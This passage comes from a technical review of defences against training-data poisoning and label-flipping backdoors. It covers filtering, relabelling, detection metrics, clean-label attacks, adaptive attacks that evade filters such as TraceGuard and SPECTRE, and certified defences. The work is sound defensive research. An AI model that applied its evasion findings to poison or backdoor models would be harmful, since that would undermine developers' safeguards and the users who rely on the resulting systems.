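Deletion has the most supporting evidence. In 22 settings with wrong labels, Li and colleagues deleted the examples their check flagged and retrained the model. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 points on average. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed it by less than two points in either direction. In the 11 settings where they compared methods, average accuracy was 90.2% with their check, 90.3% with Confident Learning and 85.8% when they deleted the examples with the highest training loss.

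Those datasets had many wrong labels, up to about 60%. Deletion helps less when errors are rare or too many examples are removed. *LEMoN* reports that a CLIP model trained on the 1 million least suspicious of CC3M's 2.9 million pairs did worse on average on new classification tasks than a model trained on all the pairs.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. Three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspicious apps out of 870,514. Neither deleting suspected apps nor flipping the labels of those 7,598 improved the model that predicts which apps Google will remove, and the largest change in AUROC was a loss of 0.0055. The paper suggests that many of the suspects were difficult cases that helped the model find the boundary between the classes. The test labels also contained the same kinds of error as the training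 labels, so correct predictions could have lowered a better model's score.

Relabelling keeps the example, but it turns each false alarm into a new error. If the defender relabelled everything flagged in the first row of the table above, 150 missed flips and 2,425 newly wrong labels would remain, even if every flagged flip got its correct label back. The number of wrong labels would rise from 1,500 to 2,575.

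By the same calculation, relabelling does much better when the list is accurate. When the trimmed class-centre margin catches 90% of the truck→deer flips, it also flags only 69 correct labels, so relabelling could leave as few as 219 wrong labels. At the same catch rate on dog→cat, it flags 2,082 correct labels, and relabelling would raise the number of wrong labels to 2,232.

The replacement labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues' check proposed the true class for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can leave errors in place or add new ones.

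Down-weighting makes a suspicious example count for less during training. A weight of 0.1 gives 1,350 flipped labels roughly the influence of 135, and the correct labels flagged with them also keep a tenth of their influence. Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise for examples with borderline scores, but it helped less than deletion in Yang, Xu and Lai's tests on preference labels. Dey and Islam did not test relabelling or down-weighting against FLIP, but they suggest trying both.

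Human review takes the most time but can reverse false alarms. At ten seconds each, 3,775 flagged examples would take about ten and a half hours. The professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study recognised 91.7% of flipped labels and wrongly flagged 9.1% of clean images. At those rates, reviewers would confirm about 1,238 flips and wrongly reject about 221 correct labels, which would raise the precision of the deletions from 36% to 85%. Actual precision would probably be lower, because the correctly labelled examples that a check flags tend to be confusing.

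Reviewers should also expect most flagged labels to be correct, as with the captions that LEMoN flagged. Of the 200 examples that LEMoN ranked most suspicious in each dataset, only 10.0% were mislabeled in CIFAR-10 and 20.5% in CIFAR-100.

### When a better detection score picks the worse method

Dey and Islam gave five checks the same budget of 2,728 deletions on dog→cat and retrained the model on what each one kept.

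| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity margin | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Trimmed class-centre margin | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Class-centre margin | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7% | 23.0% |

The two checks with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. A defender who chose Confident Learning over the trimmed margin for its higher AUROC would have had 2.6 times the attack success.

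AUROC is misleading here because it covers the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only about the top 5%. Suppose two checks each rank 1,500 flipped labels among 48,500 correct ones. The first ranks 70% of the flipped labels at the very top and scatters the rest at random, for an AUROC of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The second ranks all the flipped labels just below the 4,850 most suspicious correct labels, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the defender deletes 2,700 labels, the second check removes no flipped labels despite its higher AUROC, while the first removes at least 1,050.

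AUPRC depends much more on the top of the ranking, and in the table it correctly separates the class-centre checks from the others. It still doesn't predict how safe the retrained model will be. On truck→deer, neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning had similar AUPRCs, 0.614 and 0.584, but the attack success rates after retraining were 8.6% and 51.3%.

Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals, such as the trimmed margin's higher AUPRC but slightly worse result on dog→cat. These are less convincing because the table appears to give single runs, and the trimmed margin's attack success had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs, about the size of the dog→cat gap. The gap between Confident Learning and the trimmed margin is far too large for variation between runs to explain.

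A better detection score can also make almost no difference to the model trained on the filtered data. On MSCOCO captions with planted errors, LEMoN had an AUROC of 0.956, against 0.938 for CLIP similarity. The researchers then used each method to delete the most suspicious 40% of pairs, trained a captioning model on the rest, and scored how closely its captions matched human ones. The model scored 126.7 with LEMoN, 126.5 with CLIP similarity, and 116.7 without filtering.

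### When catching more poison stops helping

Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more poison no longer lowers attack success. Their main evidence comes from dog→cat flips chosen to evade the class-centre margin check. This check and the neighbour-disagreement check each deleted 5% of the data. The margin check caught 28.4% of the flips and neighbour disagreement caught 45.0%, but attack success after retraining was 24.2% and 22.2% respectively, a difference too small for three runs to confirm.

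The results were similar for their other attacks. The trimmed margin's AUPRC was 0.789 on car→truck, 0.786 on cat→dog and 0.727 on dog→cat, yet attack success after retraining was between 24.3% and 24.6% on all three. The comparison is rough because even a model trained on correct labels confuses some pairs of classes more than others.

But a check that catches 45% of the flips leaves more than half of them in place, so this evidence shows only that partial removal can achieve little. Removing the rest might still help. The ToxicTextCLIP attack, for example, still worked with only the few poisoned pairs that TraceGuard missed. The TraceGuard researchers trained models on several versions of that dataset to separate the effect of removing poisoned examples from the effect of removing clean ones.

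| Examples removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Random clean examples, as many as TraceGuard removed | 94.4% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 91.7% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |

Removing clean examples may even have strengthened the attack, perhaps because the remaining poison then made up a larger share of the data. But each row is a single training run, and the undefended attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the main experiment, so differences of about ten points may be chance.

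Retraining can fail even when every deleted example was poisoned, because any poison the developer missed stays in the training data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines the problem of undoing an attack when the developer has identified only part of the manipulated data. Unlearning methods adjust the trained model directly, using the known examples to weaken what it learned from all the manipulated data. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) reports that one such method removed 93.7% of the poison's effect, while deleting the identified poison and retraining from scratch removed 40.7%.

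Unlearning also depends on first finding most of the manipulated data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. On dog→cat, neighbour disagreement with a threshold of 0.5 finds only 67.7%.

### Deletions from data without poison

A defender usually doesn't know whether an attack has happened, so how much clean data a filter deletes matters as much as its recall. *TraceGuard* reports deleting 5% of clean examples from CC3M, 5% from COCO's validation set and 10% from its training set. When those three sources were mixed equally with CIRR, an image-retrieval dataset, the filter deleted 20% overall, and CC3M lost the most.

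Agreement between several features didn't prevent false alarms. With CC3M alone, the filter deleted 43% of the clean examples that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of the six features.

TraceGuard always removes some data. If no group stands out clearly enough, it removes 1%, the smallest share it considers. Li and colleagues' check was less disruptive, deleting at most 1.2% of any clean training set and changing accuracy by at most 0.13 points after retraining.

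A deleted example is weak evidence against the person who supplied it. *TraceGuard* warns against treating removal as proof of malice, and a company should review the flagged labels before it accuses or bans an annotator.

### What a test should report

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Few papers reported computing costs or tested attackers who knew the defence, and many said too little about what the defence does when there is no attack. A useful test of a label check should include at least the following:

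1. Attack success after retraining, next to the rate without a defence and the rate for a model trained on correct labels.
2. Clean accuracy for the same models. A fall doesn't always mean that the filter deleted too much clean data. With the Shadowcast attack, the TraceGuard researchers deleted only poison and accuracy still fell from 90.2% to 69.7%.
3. The number of correct labels lost from each class and each source. A loss of 2% overall could include most of a rare class.
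4. Several training runs, with the variation between them. Over three runs of Text-Guided Backdoor without a defence, attack success averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a single run could make a useless filter look effective.
5. Random deletion of the same number of examples. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from training on less data and not from the check.
6. A run on data without planted poison, using the same cut-off rule and followed by retraining. This shows what the defender pays when there was no attack.

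## Poison that the checks miss

Label checks can miss poison when the attacker has altered the inputs but the labels are correct, when two classes look so alike that a false label looks plausible, or when the attacker has chosen the poison to evade the check.

### Altered images with correct labels

If a faint pattern on correctly labelled photographs of deer barely changes an encoder's features, those features still lie among the features of other deer photographs. Their neighbour disagreement and class-centre margin stay close to zero, so no cut-off separates them from clean photographs. The defender has to look for the change in the images themselves, or for an unusually dense group of similar examples.

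Some clean-label attacks leave evidence that a label check can use. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) tested attacks that make a model classify one chosen photograph of a frog as a ship. The attacker alters photographs of ships so that they resemble frogs in a network's features but still look like ships to a person. A check that uses those features can then flag the label "ship", even though it is correct.

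The defender in these tests trained a small classifier on features from a pretrained network, with only 50 images per class. The attacker poisoned 14% of the data and knew which network the defender used. The table gives average attack success over four network designs, counting only attacks that always worked without a defence.

| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Class centres over many layers |
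|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66% | 55% | 4% |
| Gradient Matching | 48% | 66% | 4% |

The last column shows the results for De Gaspari and colleagues' own method. It summarises each image by the mean and variance of the signals at many layers of the network, then finds the class whose centre is most similar to that summary. If that class differs from the image's label, the method deletes the image. After filtering, accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of a model trained on clean data. Another filter, EPIC, stopped all three attacks but cut accuracy from 89% to 74% or lower.

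The neighbour vote may have failed because there was so much poison. About 70 of the dataset's 500 images (14%) were poisoned. The dataset should contain only 50 ships, so poisoned ships may have outnumbered clean ones.

The good results for class centres also have limits. The pretrained network had learned from other images of the same ten classes, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid the check. All three attacks work by making images resemble another class. An attack that adds a trigger pattern to photographs of deer doesn't have to do that, and these tests included no trigger attacks.

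Poisoned pairs are also harder to detect when their captions are accurate. In the CASCADE tests by Chen and colleagues, CLIP similarity detected Label Consistent, an attack that keeps captions accurate, with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with at least 0.90 for the other eight attacks. CASCADE reached 0.945 on Label Consistent, and training on the pairs it kept reduced attack success from 83.6% to 0.8%.

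Density checks help against some attacks of this kind. *TraceGuard* reports that measuring the density of each image's neighbourhood detected 75% of the poison from MP-Nav at a 5% false positive rate, probably because that attack selects images that lie close together. The same check detected at most 7% of the poison from each of four other attacks, so a defender can't rely on density alone.

### Classes that overlap

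Label checks have a different problem with dogs and cats. Some photographs of dogs lie among cats in the feature space, so the label "cat" looks ordinary on them. Dey and Islam count how many such photographs an attacker could use. For each photograph of a dog, they calculate the neighbour disagreement it would have if its label were "cat":

score after relabelling = 1 − share of its 20 nearest neighbours labelled "cat"

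If 12 of a dog's 20 neighbours are cats, flipping its label to cat gives a score of 0.4, and a check with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the flip. If only one is a cat, the score is 0.95 and the check would catch it. The count for dog→cat is the number of dogs that score 0.5 or less. Computing this count requires features and correct labels, but doesn't require running an attack or training a model.

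Dey and Islam calculated the count for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, then attacked four of them. Their defence was the trimmed class-centre margin on DINOv2 features.

| Pair | Possible unnoticed flips | AUPRC of the defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| car→truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
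| cat→dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| dog→cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The defence ranks flips less accurately as the number of possible unnoticed flips rises, but attack success after retraining is almost identical for counts of 72 and 265. Dey and Islam therefore use the count only to separate pairs with a count of zero from the rest.

Even that use has little support. Of the 90 pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them, truck→deer. The flips for that pair also came from Jha and colleagues, whereas Dey and Islam generated the rest. The other three pairs they trained models for are among the four with the highest counts. Nobody has tested whether the defence removes the attack on the remaining 57 pairs, which have counts from 1 to 43.

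The count can also be too low, because it assumes that all the neighbours have correct labels. Flips that lie close together make one another's labels look consistent, so a neighbour check can miss them. On dog→cat, a neighbour check with a cut-off of 0.5 missed about 485 of the 1,500 flips. At most 85 of the 1,500 were not dogs labelled "cat", so at least 400 of the missed flips were dogs labelled "cat", well above the count of 265.

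Dey and Islam argue that a count of zero stays zero regardless. But trucks labelled "deer" could also hide one another if there were enough of them in one part of the feature space. The neighbour check missed about 130 flips on truck→deer, but this doesn't settle the question, because up to 494 of the flips in that set were of other kinds, and the missed flips may have been among those.

Dey and Islam provide better evidence that truck→deer is hard to attack unnoticed. When they restricted the attacker to flips with a neighbour disagreement of at most 0.9, attack success on truck→deer fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. On dog→cat, tighter limits weakened the attack gradually.

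Calculating the count requires the correct labels, so a defender can't do it from suspect data. The count is more useful to researchers, who can use it to choose difficult pairs for testing. A defence tested only against attacks like truck→deer may look much stronger than it is.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Every detector relies on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that such an assumption is unavoidable, because finding backdoored examples without one is not a well-defined task. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to create poison that violates it.

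*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows that poison can evade five filters that delete unusual training examples. The filters used training loss, distance to nearby examples, distance to the class centre, and two measures based on particular directions in the data. Existing attacks failed against them, but new attacks designed with the filters in mind succeeded with only 3% poison. These attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used.

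These filters suit errors that arise independently, but an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal. Poisoned examples also don't need to have high training loss. The tests favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add whole examples, which a dishonest annotator can't do. The models were simple linear classifiers.

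Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in a trained model's features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison from six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. Against two attacks designed to prevent the separation, it found 6.9% and 0%. None of the four detectors tested found more than 13.3% of the poison from either attack.

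After SPECTRE and retraining, these two attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Adapting the first attack to evade detection lowered its success rate without a defence from 89.0% to 76.5%. Evasion was much less effective with around 1,000 poisoned images than with 150.

A class-centre check might find the poison that the four detectors missed, because the two attacks still put false labels on images from many classes and a frozen encoder has never learned the trigger. Qi and colleagues didn't include such a check in their comparison, so these results don't show that label checks would fail in the same way.

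Attackers can design label flips to avoid a particular check. Dey and Islam designed an attack that changed dog labels to cat while avoiding the class-centre check, which found only 1.4% of the flips. The neighbour check found 58.5% of them, although it had ranked ordinary flips much less accurately than the class-centre check. The neighbour check was also harder to avoid. With the same limit on how suspicious a flip could look, the attacker could find 579 flips that escaped the class-centre check but only five that escaped the neighbour check.

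However, switching checks did little to protect the retrained model. The table shows attack success after retraining, averaged over three runs. It repeats the earlier comparison, in which each check deleted 5% of the data, and adds an attack designed to avoid the neighbour check.

| Check the attacker tried to avoid | Defender uses the class-centre check | Defender uses the neighbour check |
|---|---|---|
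| Class-centre check | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Neighbour check | 15.8% | 13.8% |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant, and only just.

Avoiding the checks also made the attack far weaker. Deletion reduced the adapted attacks' success by only four to five points in this test, so they must have succeeded less than 30% of the time without any defence, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. The class-centre check had already reduced the ordinary attack's success to 24.3%, so an attacker who evaded the check had almost the same success as one who ignored it.

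A more capable attacker might get more poison past the check. The attacker in these tests chose which labels to flip, but didn't choose the replacement labels or redesign the rest of the attack to evade the check. Dey and Islam don't claim that their defence resists adaptive attackers.

### Evasion in captioned data

TraceGuard reports similar tests on image-and-text data, with attackers who knew how its filter worked. The table compares three original attacks with adapted versions that the filter detected poorly. Attack success is averaged over three training runs.

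| Attack | Poison found | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, adapted | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, adapted | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, adapted | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

The adapted BadCLIP++ attack avoided the filter almost completely, but it hardly worked even without a filter. MP-Nav also lost most of its strength. A defender who looked only at the share of poison found would have concluded that the filter failed badly against BadCLIP++, even though the adapted attack was much less dangerous than the original.

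The filter's real failure was against Text-Guided Backdoor, where it missed most of the poison and deleted 9.9% of the clean examples, up from 5.3%. The attack showed no sign of weakening. The size of the loss is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs. Without the filter, the adapted attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

CASCADE's detection performance dropped less when Chen and colleagues tested it against attacks adapted to evade it. Its average AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.958 against an attack aimed at its first stage, and to 0.948 and 0.939 against two attacks aimed at both stages.

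### Certified defences

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a specified limit can do more than a certain amount of harm. Testing a defence against more attacks can't establish this, because the next attack might still succeed. For label flips, a certificate might prove that a model will classify a particular photograph as a truck no matter which ten training labels an attacker changes. The defender doesn't have to find the flipped labels, but the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker flips eleven.

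The filters' protection depends heavily on how much poison the attacker can add. Koh and colleagues discuss a guarantee that Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017 for two of the five filters used together. On a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, it ruled out any attack that would greatly increase a linear classifier's error at poison rates of up to 3%. At 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues found an attack that raised the error by 39 percentage points. The guarantee was weaker on photographs of dogs and fish, and the same filters can fail on other data even at 3%, as they did when Koh and colleagues attacked the spam classifier.

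That certificate covers attackers who add examples. For attackers who alter only the labels, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, cite a 2020 method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that gives a statistical limit on the damage to linear models. Dey and Islam cite a 2025 paper by Sabanayagam and colleagues that extends label certificates to some neural networks. Its certificates are exact, so they determine whether a permitted set of flips could change a prediction, which a looser limit can leave open.

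Earlier certificates assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training. But a company that keeps updating a chatbot with users' feedback also faces attackers who watch how the model changes and adjust their next contributions. Bose and colleagues give a general way to limit the harm from such attackers and work it out for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

A simplified example shows how a guarantee can cover every strategy. Suppose a system estimates the average of a stream of ratings and updates the estimate after each one:

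new estimate = (1 − η − ησ) × old estimate + η × new rating

Here η controls the size of each update and σ pulls the estimate towards zero. Genuine ratings average 2, every rating must lie between −10 and 10, and each has a 3% chance of coming from the attacker. If σ is 0, the estimate settles around the average of the ratings received. The attacker can raise that average to at most 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 10, or 2.24, and can push it no lower than 1.64, so the largest possible shift is 0.36. Watching the updates doesn't help the attacker exceed these limits, because the attacker still supplies only 3% of the ratings and can't go beyond the permitted range.

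Setting σ to 0.5 divides the long-run estimate by 1.5. The largest shift falls to 0.24, but the estimate is about 1.33 even without an attack. Bose and colleagues use their certificates to choose settings that balance this loss of accuracy against the worst possible attack.

Most of these guarantees cover much simpler models than the ones in the FLIP tests. The certificates by Steinhardt, Rosenfeld, Bose and their colleagues apply to linear models or simple averages, not to a ResNet-32 trained from scratch. The proofs for robust preference training have a similar restriction. A defender could still use label certificates by training a linear classifier on features from a frozen encoder. Flipped labels can't change those features, so the only part that learns from the labels is a linear model of the kind Rosenfeld and colleagues studied.
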